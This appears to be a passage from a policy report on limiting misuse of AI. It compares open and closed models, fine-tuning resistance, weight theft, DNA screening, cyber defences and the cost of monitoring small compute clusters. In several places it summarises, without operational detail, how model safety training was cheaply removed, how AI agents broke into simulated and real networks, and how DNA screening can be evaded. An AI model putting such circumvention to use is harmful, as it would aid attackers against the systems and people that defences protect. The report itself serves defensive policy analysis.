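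The gap has not followed a clear trend. AISI's estimate for cyber was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, fell to between 4 and 7 months in July 2026, and has broadly held since. On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025, slightly less than the four months given earlier for 2026. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, which is how Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93.

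These estimates could be too low for several reasons. Companies may have had equally capable private models before they released anything, as Raschka notes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with the same score. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding problems, which could widen the gap three to nine months later.

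Other biases make the gap look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky, which favours closed models if testers run more of them. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to maximise their performance.

Open models seem to lag further in cybersecurity than in general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. One possible reason is that filters on closed models keep exploits out of the answers that competitors can collect and train on. If so, deployment safeguards also lengthen open models' lag in cybersecurity.

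The estimates suggest that the controls protect a new ability for about two to eight months after a closed model makes it public. Defenders can use that time to fix software, as they did with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived within five months. Barry's comparison puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview, so the head start may have been somewhat longer than that. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing its weights made little difference by comparison.

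An international agreement could make the protection last longer, but halting frontier development would not be enough, because open developers would catch up within months. If weight security and deployment safeguards are to do more than delay misuse, the fourth premise also requires a rule against releasing the weights of models above an agreed level of capability. Such a rule would give up the benefits that open models bring.

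### Making open models resist harmful fine-tuning

Developers can also build the protection into the weights so that it survives an open release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make the finished model hard to retrain. To make retraining harder, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy on harmful material during training and adjusts the original so that this fine-tuning is less effective. Attackers can still fine-tune with data or settings that the developer did not try.

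So far, undoing such protections has taken little compute, as in the biology experiments and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss described earlier. Restoring the filtered language model's dangerous knowledge would have to take about two million times as much compute before it needed a site large enough for inspectors to find.

No method could achieve that for small models, because an attacker can always train a new model from scratch. For a model as small as those in the biology experiments, this takes far less computing than such a site could supply. Greater resistance could still stop people who lack the data or skill for a longer attack, even if they have enough chips.

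These methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave data on viral proteins out of training without making a model much worse at most other work, but finding and fixing software flaws requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack without any fine-tuning, so resistance to fine-tuning would not have prevented it. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, although several used together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

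### Whether an agreement could require weight security

A single theft of model weights can undo everyone else's precautions, because the thief can make unlimited copies. If five companies hold frontier weights and each has a 5 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, assuming the thefts are independent. If four of the companies cut their risk to 1 per cent and the fifth does nothing, the chance is still about 9 per cent, and most of it comes from the fifth. Parties to an agreement would therefore have good reason to require a minimum level of security from everyone.

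The requirement could build on an existing standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its 43 controls are based on a catalogue that the US government already uses for its own computer systems, and inspectors could check many of them in person, especially those for buildings and hardware. Under the draft treaty, large chip clusters would already be in monitored sites, so inspectors would not need a separate system of visits.

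Checking that a company has good defences is much easier than checking that nobody has got past them. A stolen chip would be missing from an inventory, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original file in place. SecurityWeek noted in 2024 that skilled intruders could do this without altering the file, so the owner might never know. A company that discovered a theft might also keep quiet, particularly if the agreement penalised poor security.

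Inspections could help attackers steal model weights, because an inspector who learns exactly how a rival's data centre protects its weights also learns where to attack it. The attackers that SL4 and SL5 guard against include the intelligence agencies of the governments most likely to sign an agreement. The parties could use inspectors from an international body, or let each government certify its own companies and share only the results. International inspectors could still leak what they learn, and self-certification requires governments to trust each other about the very thing they want to verify.

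A ban on releasing weights would be easier to verify. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model for download, and the parties can test whether it exceeds the agreed limit.

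## Defences against biological and cyber attacks

Defences against biological and cyber attacks have to cope with any misuse that model-weight security and deployment safeguards fail to prevent. They include DNA-order screening, disease monitoring and vaccines against biological attacks, and software patching against cyber attacks.

These defences protect the target, so they don't depend on how many chips an attacker has. A DNA supplier that refuses an order stops the buyer whether the buyer planned the attack with one chip, ten thousand or none. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software, nobody can use that flaw against it. Extra chips help an attacker mainly against defences that work only some of the time, because they allow more attempts.

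### The case for adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) makes the general case for such defences. It argues that controls on who may build or use a capable model get harder to maintain as more developers catch up, and that they restrict good uses along with bad ones. It concludes that society should also reduce the harm an AI capability causes once it has spread. The paper describes a three-step cycle: identify the risks, assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. It concedes that this is unusually difficult for AI because the technology changes quickly, the effects could be very large, and the path from use to harm is sometimes indirect.

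Few people have measured how well these defences work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and treats them as a backup in case technical safeguards fail. The fourth premise of the frontier-only argument requires more of them, because they are almost the only protection left against anyone with a capable open-weight model.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

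An AI model can give someone instructions or a genetic sequence, but the sequence has to be turned into a physical virus before it can infect anyone. One way to do that is to buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies that make it to order, and these orders can be screened.

The supplier's software compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine researchers order such sequences too, so a match does not prove bad intent, and the supplier also checks who the customer is. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from ASPR in the American health department, recommends that suppliers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and that all parties keep records of the transfer. It recommends that makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, carry out similar checks.

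Screening DNA orders was voluntary in the United States for years. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy, NSTM-6, that makes it a condition of federal research money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, sets out the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security, in its guidance on the previous framework, describes screening in stretches of 200 nucleotides.

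The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software by trying to fool it. New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

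Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any supplier. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address screening. NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, partly because firms that screen must currently compete with firms that save money by not screening.

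Other governments have also moved slowly. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the government planned to tighten controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would legally require screening across the EU. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

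### What screening misses

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, so it can miss a dangerous protein that AI tools have redesigned to have a different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this entirely on computers by generating altered versions of proteins of concern. Suppliers' software could not reliably detect them. After the team and the software's developers improved it, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work. This is fairly encouraging, since the fix took months and reached suppliers before anyone was known to have exploited the weakness, but screening will need continual updating as design tools improve.

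The rules leave other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* reporting, reports several experts' reactions to NSTM-6. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) welcomed the policy but warned that someone could split an order among suppliers into pieces too short to need screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and excludes the many benchtop machines already in use, and that someone could alter a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part.

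Even with good screening, some suppliers would miss dangerous orders. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If one supplier in ten missed such orders, an attacker who tried five at random would have a 41 per cent chance of reaching at least one that did (1 − 0.9⁵). If the first refusal led to a police visit that stopped the attacker, the chance would be 10 per cent. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters about as much as refusing them, and NSTM-6 requires approved software to report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers to limit what they disclose so that attackers cannot tell which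 ones are weak.

Screening is probably most useful against people with limited skill, who need to buy what an expert could make. It does little against a state programme that has its own equipment.

### Detection, vaccines and hospitals

If someone releases a pathogen, the damage depends on how soon others notice and what they can do about it. If infections double every three days, health authorities that detect the outbreak two weeks earlier will face about one twenty-fifth as many cases when they start to respond. Early detection also helps against natural epidemics, so governments have reasons besides AI to pay for it.

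Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but about eleven months still passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. A disease that spreads quickly can do most of its harm in that time. Until a vaccine arrives, people have to rely on protective equipment, isolation and hospitals with room for more patients. Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness.

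Preparations for biological attacks are patchy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as structurally unable to detect and respond to certain classes of threat. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen the country's defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, including commitments from companies. The lab will take time to produce anything hospitals can use.

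### Patching and ordinary security practice

Cybersecurity has an advantage over medicine because a fix can reach millions of machines in a day. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend. The developer writes a correction, called a patch, and each user installs it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the mistake was, so the users most at risk are those who have not yet installed it.

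Large organisations find it hard to install every patch on every machine. If a company has 100 internet-connected machines and each has a 1 per cent chance of lacking an important update, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is open to attack. An AI agent will check all 100, which a human intruder might not bother to do.

Early access to strong models lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have the same tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and software companies are now fixing flaws unusually quickly. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that major providers fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on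 most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. These fixes protect only the organisations that install them, and each batch reveals more flaws that attackers can try to exploit in those that don't.

Much of the remaining protection is routine. Organisations can require a second proof of identity at login, close unused accounts, restrict what each account can reach, keep offline backups and watch for unusual activity. These measures limit the damage even when the attacker knows of a flaw that nobody has patched.

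### The attacks of autumn 2026

British incident reports give some evidence of how well cyber defences work. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the NCSC in November 2026, describes a rise in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rise began in September and affected several sectors. The attackers used software that security specialists had written to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

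The NCSC found that these agents exploited familiar weaknesses. They were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working by hand, and could find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw, and the agents produced so much conspicuous activity on a network that defenders could easily detect them.

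That is good evidence that the defences work against the attacks the NCSC knows about. Quieter attacks are less likely to be in its sample, and the NCSC warns that future tools may do more to avoid detection.

There is also evidence that many organisations do not follow good practice. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, although the count does not show how the attackers got in. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

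David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defence is not yet reliable. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker's agent can fail repeatedly and try again, but a defender's agent can cause an outage by shutting down the wrong hospital system.

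### Whether good practice will stay sufficient

The attackers in the NCSC's reports were not using the strongest models without restrictions, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what such access would make possible. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Zero Energy's designers left no deliberate route in, and its security controls are stronger than those of the weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through, in April. With their cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

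Ordinary customers cannot use the models in this condition, and the test used a simulation rather than a real company with staff watching the alarms. But AISI estimates that open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities by about the middle of 2027.

The NCSC responded to the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, telling all organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. Many organisations will struggle to patch that quickly. Updates sometimes break other software, so careful administrators test them first, and some hospital and factory equipment runs on programs whose makers no longer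 issue patches.

### When attackers have the advantage

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation can be enough. They expect AI to produce some "offense-dominant" technologies, possibly including biological weapons, for which attacking is fairly cheap and defending is impractically difficult. They add that even a defence that would eventually work can come too late. It may be possible to secure all critical computer systems eventually, but AI will probably be able to attack them before that work is finished.

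The second point fits cybersecurity well. A program has a limited number of serious flaws, each repair is permanent, and developers can use the same models as attackers to check new code before releasing it. Over time this should favour defenders of maintained software. The danger is in the transition, which will last longest for old equipment. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Replacing the control systems of a power grid or water company could easily take longer than that.

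Biology looks more like a lasting advantage for the attacker. Human immune systems can't all be patched like software, and a vaccine against one pathogen may not work against the next. However, Scher and colleagues offer bioweapons only as a possibility, and biological attacks are difficult for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the need for laboratory skill. Better detection and faster vaccines would also make an attack less rewarding. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposals for American biosecurity partly on that idea.

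The table gives a rough judgement, as of December 2026, for each kind of misuse. It includes the fraud and influence campaigns that Puri studied. The main defences against these are checks by banks and social media companies.

| Misuse | Main defence | State of the defence | Would a lower tolerance for missing chips help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on well-maintained systems | Fast patching, ordinary security practice | Works against nearly all known attacks, but stronger models will test it | Hardly |
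| Cyberattacks on old or neglected systems | Isolation and replacement | Poor, and slow to improve | Hardly |
| Biological attack by a person with little skill | DNA-order screening | Partial, with large legal gaps | No |
| Biological attack by experts or a state | Early detection, vaccines, hospitals | Weak | No |
| Fraud and influence campaigns | Bank and platform checks, public awareness | Uneven | No |
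| Mass surveillance by a government | Courts and political opposition, where they exist | Absent where most needed | Only if monitors also checked how chips were used |

Only the first row lists a defence that already works well. The fourth premise is therefore too optimistic if it means that other controls can handle misuse in general. But chip accounting would not fill most of the gaps, because much of this misuse needs fewer chips than even the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A lower tolerance might help somewhat against very large automated cyber campaigns.

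Where no good defence exists, halting frontier development can do more, because it keeps new dangerous abilities from appearing in general-purpose models. It would also give defenders time to replace old systems and prepare vaccines before they face a better model. Scher and colleagues give offence dominance as a reason to stop more capable systems from being built.

Specialised biological models are an exception. With 16 H100s, someone could train the largest protein model from Maiwald and colleagues' experiments in about ten days, using less compute than even the draft treaty would monitor. That model is far from being a weapon, but a more dangerous one of similar size could fall outside both a frontier limit and the strictest chip count. Controls on the data would be more likely to prevent such a model, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat the governance of biological data as part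 of prevention, alongside DNA screening.

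## What it would cost to account for small amounts of compute

The other controls on misuse leave large gaps, which the parties to an agreement might try to close by counting chips more strictly. The fifth premise of the frontier-only argument is that the burden of doing so would outweigh the benefit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a good test of this premise because it is the strictest published proposal. It would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

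### The 16-chip rule

The draft treaty calls any larger group of chips a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on one task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would be a covered cluster. So would a cluster of slower chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The treaty includes the memory limit because a limit on computing speed alone would not fully protect the limits on training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reaches the same conclusion.

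Each government would have to find the covered clusters on its territory, put them in declared sites and update its register of them every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters would often have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit their limits on training. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, first at the speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second used earlier, then on the paper's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed.

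| Limit in the draft treaty | Time at the earlier speed | Time on the authors' assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: training above this needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on post-training above this | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on all training above this | 5 years | 2 years |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the lowest limit within weeks, but would need years to break the ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues think this is probably safe as long as a ban on research stops better algorithms from making small runs dangerous. The rule protects the limit on post-training much less, because the same owner could break it within months.

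The threshold of 16 H100s was also chosen to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, and the paper expects even 16 to be challenging. It calls its figures best guesses and says this one might have to fall to eight.

Their timetable suggests that the work grows as clusters shrink. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to 16 chips, would take until the second year. The entry for single chips is "Never". Scher and colleagues do not expect satellites or electricity monitoring to help with clusters of 100 chips or fewer, and would rely instead on mandatory reporting, sales records, informants and surveillance of the black market. Parshall's work on meter records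 suggests that they may be too pessimistic about electricity monitoring.

### What 16 chips can still do

The rule protects a limit on training but does not prevent most misuse. Restoring dangerous knowledge to a filtered language model took about ten hours on one chip, and three chips can hold GLM-5.3. At the rate used earlier, 16 H100s running a model with 100 billion active parameters would produce about 690 million tokens a day, enough for seven attempts at the simulated network attack. Removing a model's refusals can cost even less. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat in 2023 with one chip and $200.

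Even a rule that covered single AI chips would miss a lot of misuse. Puri found that consumer hardware could easily run nearly all of the fraud and influence campaigns in the study. One of Puri's benchmarks was Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip that US export controls do not cover. To stop such campaigns, monitors would have to track ordinary computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Extending the accounts to every high-end chip would therefore multiply the number of entries at least a hundredfold.

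Monitors would also have to know what the chips were doing, since an attacker can use chips that appear in the accounts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers classifying the inference running on monitored chips. Because inference needs so few chips, this method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

Less intrusive monitoring works better against forbidden training than against misuse. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that looks for signs of training in a chip's performance readings, with the aim of protecting law-abiding people's privacy. But a chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is generating a fraudulent email or an honest one, so a person or program has to read the text to tell them apart.

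According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states that did not trust the monitoring could go further and demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, have chips switched off while a rival's inspectors watched. Switching chips off would also end their legitimate use, which is a lot to give up to stop a few harmful users.

### More sites and more inspectors

The number of data centres to check rises steeply as the size threshold falls. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centres above 100 megawatts, 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts (roughly the power 10,000 H100s need), and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (about 100 H100s). Based on the middle of each range, lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would mean checking about 25 times as many sites.

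These are 70 per cent confidence intervals, and the true numbers are probably higher. Pilz and Heim relied on public data, which mostly covers smaller companies and firms that rent out space, and had little evidence on China. The industry has also grown since 2023. But they counted data centres of every kind. Only a small fraction contain large AI clusters, and inspectors would still have to find out which ones do.

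Continuous inspection on this scale would need a large staff. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same at every data centre above 10 megawatts would take 670 to 2,650 people, and extending it to every one above 0.1 megawatts would take 20,000 to 60,000. The IAEA, by comparison, monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, partly with 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that reduce the need for people on site.

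Moving small clusters into shared sites would avoid most of this staffing cost, which is why the draft treaty requires it. Part of the burden would then fall on owners: a hospital or university with three AI servers might have to send them to a building where foreign inspectors work, and reach its own data through a network. A fairly small number of large sites hold the great majority of AI chips, so each further cut in the size limit brings in many more owners but few additional chips.

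Relocation does not make undeclared clusters easier to find. A cluster of 16 chips is too small to appear in Pilz and Heim's counts, and Parshall found about 235,000 sites in the United States alone that could hide one.

False alarms would take up more time. If the register wrongly showed 20,000 chips as missing, as in the earlier example, and each took an inspector one day to resolve, clearing them would occupy about 90 people for a year, or about 360 if every quarterly update produced as many new mistakes. A treaty body could probably afford that. Cases at military and intelligence sites would be harder, because governments would resist closer inspection. Inspectors could leave some of those entries unresolved if the tolerance were several thousand chips, but almost none if it were 16.

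The draft treaty would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might consider this unfair. A lower limit would bring more sensitive sites into the system, including some that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect a state's willingness to accept intrusive inspections to depend on how much it distrusts the other parties and how seriously it takes the dangers of AI.

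### Privacy and state power

When only very large computing projects matter, monitors deal with a few well-known companies. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes this as an advantage that disappears once oversight has to cover small models and scattered hardware, because it then reaches individuals and small groups. It raises the question of what sort of privacy these users need. An investigator looking for misuse would want to know both who they are and what their work is for, but some might agree to give only their names, and others only the purpose of their work.

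A detailed register is a security risk because anyone who stole it would learn where to find thousands of poorly guarded clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that collecting information about computing in one place attracts attackers. It also warns that governments could use control over computing to suppress dissent, and that companies could use it to hold back competitors.

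The same worry applies internationally. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the most reliable verification mechanisms also provoke the strongest political objections. Remote switches and location locks would concentrate power in the few states that produce chips, mainly the United States. Countries with little computing power of their own would have to follow rules they had little influence over.

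Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their system, which would track AI researchers as well as chips. They reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligent AI might gain permanent and unrivalled power. They would also limit abuse by giving several countries joint control and defining the powers narrowly. Their argument is a reasonable defence of intrusive measures that prevent superintelligence, but it gives much less support to watching small users to catch fraudsters or hackers, who pose no comparable threat.

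### The principle of excluding small users

Girish Sastry and his co-authors had these concerns in mind when they proposed excluding small-scale AI computing in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They would also exclude all non-AI computing. They illustrate the principle with a 2023 US executive order that called for cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers who bought enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That much computing cost at least $100 million at the time, so the checks would not have affected any individual, university laboratory or start-up.

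Another of the five principles would reserve controls on computing for harms that governments must prevent in advance because nobody could compensate for them afterwards. This would exclude most fraud, since courts can punish the offender and order repayment, but would clearly include a biological attack that killed many people. However, a biological attacker may need so little computing that the controls would not work, and the paper says they cannot reliably reach small models. It concludes that society should use its large, governable computers to develop defences against what people do with "ungovernable" ones.

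The same paper notes two weaknesses in its principle. Ordinary and AI hardware may become harder to separate, for instance if developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming chips. Specialised models can also be powerful without being large. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, an amount that 32 H100s could supply in 90 days.

The 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. Governments can therefore be strict about a dangerous type of model without tracking every small cluster. Such a rule relies on honest reporting, however, and would not reveal a developer who hid a project.

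### What better technology might change

Monitoring small clusters would cost less if chips could do some of it themselves. Baker and colleagues hope that chip security features could reveal small deployments. These features would record traces of what each chip did, for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues' network taps would intercept data passing between chips for an analyst to compare with the work the operator had declared. A developer could also encrypt its model's weights so that only chips with the security features could decrypt them. The model could then run only on those chips, and monitors would know about every use, however small.

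That would be a great improvement for closed models, mainly by keeping the weights contained. It would do nothing about open-weight models, which anyone can run on a chip without the features. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved technical problems, such as how to trust a chip made by a rival's supplier, and say that owners might have to replace insecure chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published.

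### Tracing attackers and raising the price of chips

Chip accounts can help against misuse even when they do not prevent it. If police seize a server, they could use its serial numbers to trace the buyer. Wasil and colleagues describe similar uses of customs and financial records. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks the buyers of American defence exports before and after shipment. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million.

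Cloud records may be even more useful, because an attacker who rents chips leaves a record of the account and payment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure hardware that would let data centres keep verifiable records of their work. Investigators could use these records to check claims about an incident during a model's training or testing, and similar records might help show whether a customer used a provider's chips in an attack. Data centres without the hardware would not have such records.

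Sales records and cloud logs help an investigation only after police have a suspect, a seized machine or the name of a provider, because a phishing email or a dangerous DNA sequence carries no trace of the chip that produced it. Sellers can still record every sale, and cloud companies can still keep their logs, even if the agreement does not treat a few thousand missing chips as a violation.

Stricter control of sales would also make illicit chips scarcer and more expensive. If the black-market price of an H100 rose to three times the 2025 price of about $31,000, a buyer of one chip would pay about $62,000 more, while a project buying 10,000 would pay over $600 million more. The increase might deter a poor criminal from buying an H100, but they could use a consumer chip or rent an H100 for a few dollars an hour. Undercover operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers, might deter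 small buyers more because they add a risk of arrest. Scher and colleagues include them among their methods for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

### What a lower tolerance would buy

The benefit of a lower tolerance is easiest to measure for cyberattacks, where more chips allow more attempts. The table assumes that an attacker hides as many chips as the tolerance allows and runs a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each attempt takes 100 million tokens, as in the tests of Kimi K3.

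| Hidden H100s | Attempts per day | What monitors would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 335 to 1,325 data centres |
| 1,000 | 430 | More than that, but no reliable count exists |
| 100 | 43 | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres |
| 16 | 7 | Possible hiding places in the hundreds of thousands |
| 1 | One every two or three days | Every AI chip |

Cutting the tolerance from 10,000 chips to 16 would reduce the largest hidden campaign about 600-fold. That would help considerably if attackers could not use declared chips instead. Even then, a careful attacker with one good target might need only a few attempts.

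Accounting for small amounts of compute would do almost nothing against the biology fine-tuning and the fraud campaigns, so the fifth premise is sound for misuse. Governments would get more for their money from better DNA screening or faster patching.

The stronger reason to watch small clusters is frontier development itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could force monitors to cover them. Better algorithms would also require monitoring smaller clusters. At the threefold annual rate used earlier, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection, and it would eventually reach consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they would restrict research into better algorithms instead.

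## How arms-control treaties decided what could go undetected

Because small violations are expensive to find, negotiators of nuclear, chemical and biological treaties have had to decide since the 1950s how much could go undetected. Some of their decisions lasted for decades, while others failed or had to be fixed.

### Adequate and effective verification

American officials developed the idea of adequate verification in the 1960s and 1970s. The physicist Allan Krass defended it in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Krass concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that a verification system could keep working only if the standard was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. He thought a standard that treats all violations as equally important would break down under the political tensions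 it helps to create.

Krass argued that verification has two purposes, deterring cheating and building confidence, and that these can conflict. Inspectors who try to catch everything collect more ambiguous evidence than anyone can resolve, and suspicion grows. If inspectors aim mainly to reassure, the parties become complacent and may be tempted to stretch the rules. Krass conceded that verification does little to deter minor stretching either way, so an adequate system also depends on both sides showing restraint.

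The standard rested on the view that when each side already has thousands of warheads, a few more change the military balance very little. Krass observed that people who disputed the verification of a treaty were often really disputing this view.

President Ronald Reagan's administration asked for more. In a 1985 statement published by the American Presidency Project, Reagan said that accepting anything less than strict compliance with every provision would undermine the arms-control process. He repeated the demand in a secret directive in February 1987, now public as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. The directive gives a continuing pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason he stopped observing the SALT agreements in 1986. Those agreements had capped long-range missiles and bombers in the 1970s. But Reagan also called the second agreement flawed, and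 the Senate had never ratified it. Krass pointed out that three earlier presidents had found Soviet compliance with SALT excellent on the same evidence.

*The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, made the critics' case. It rejects several assumptions behind the older standard, including that violations are irrelevant because the advantages gained in secret are insignificant. It argues that Soviet violations were often militarily significant and that Moscow faced almost no consequences for them. It also cites 1986 polls in which 65 per cent of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word and 81 per cent believed it had broken the second SALT agreement.

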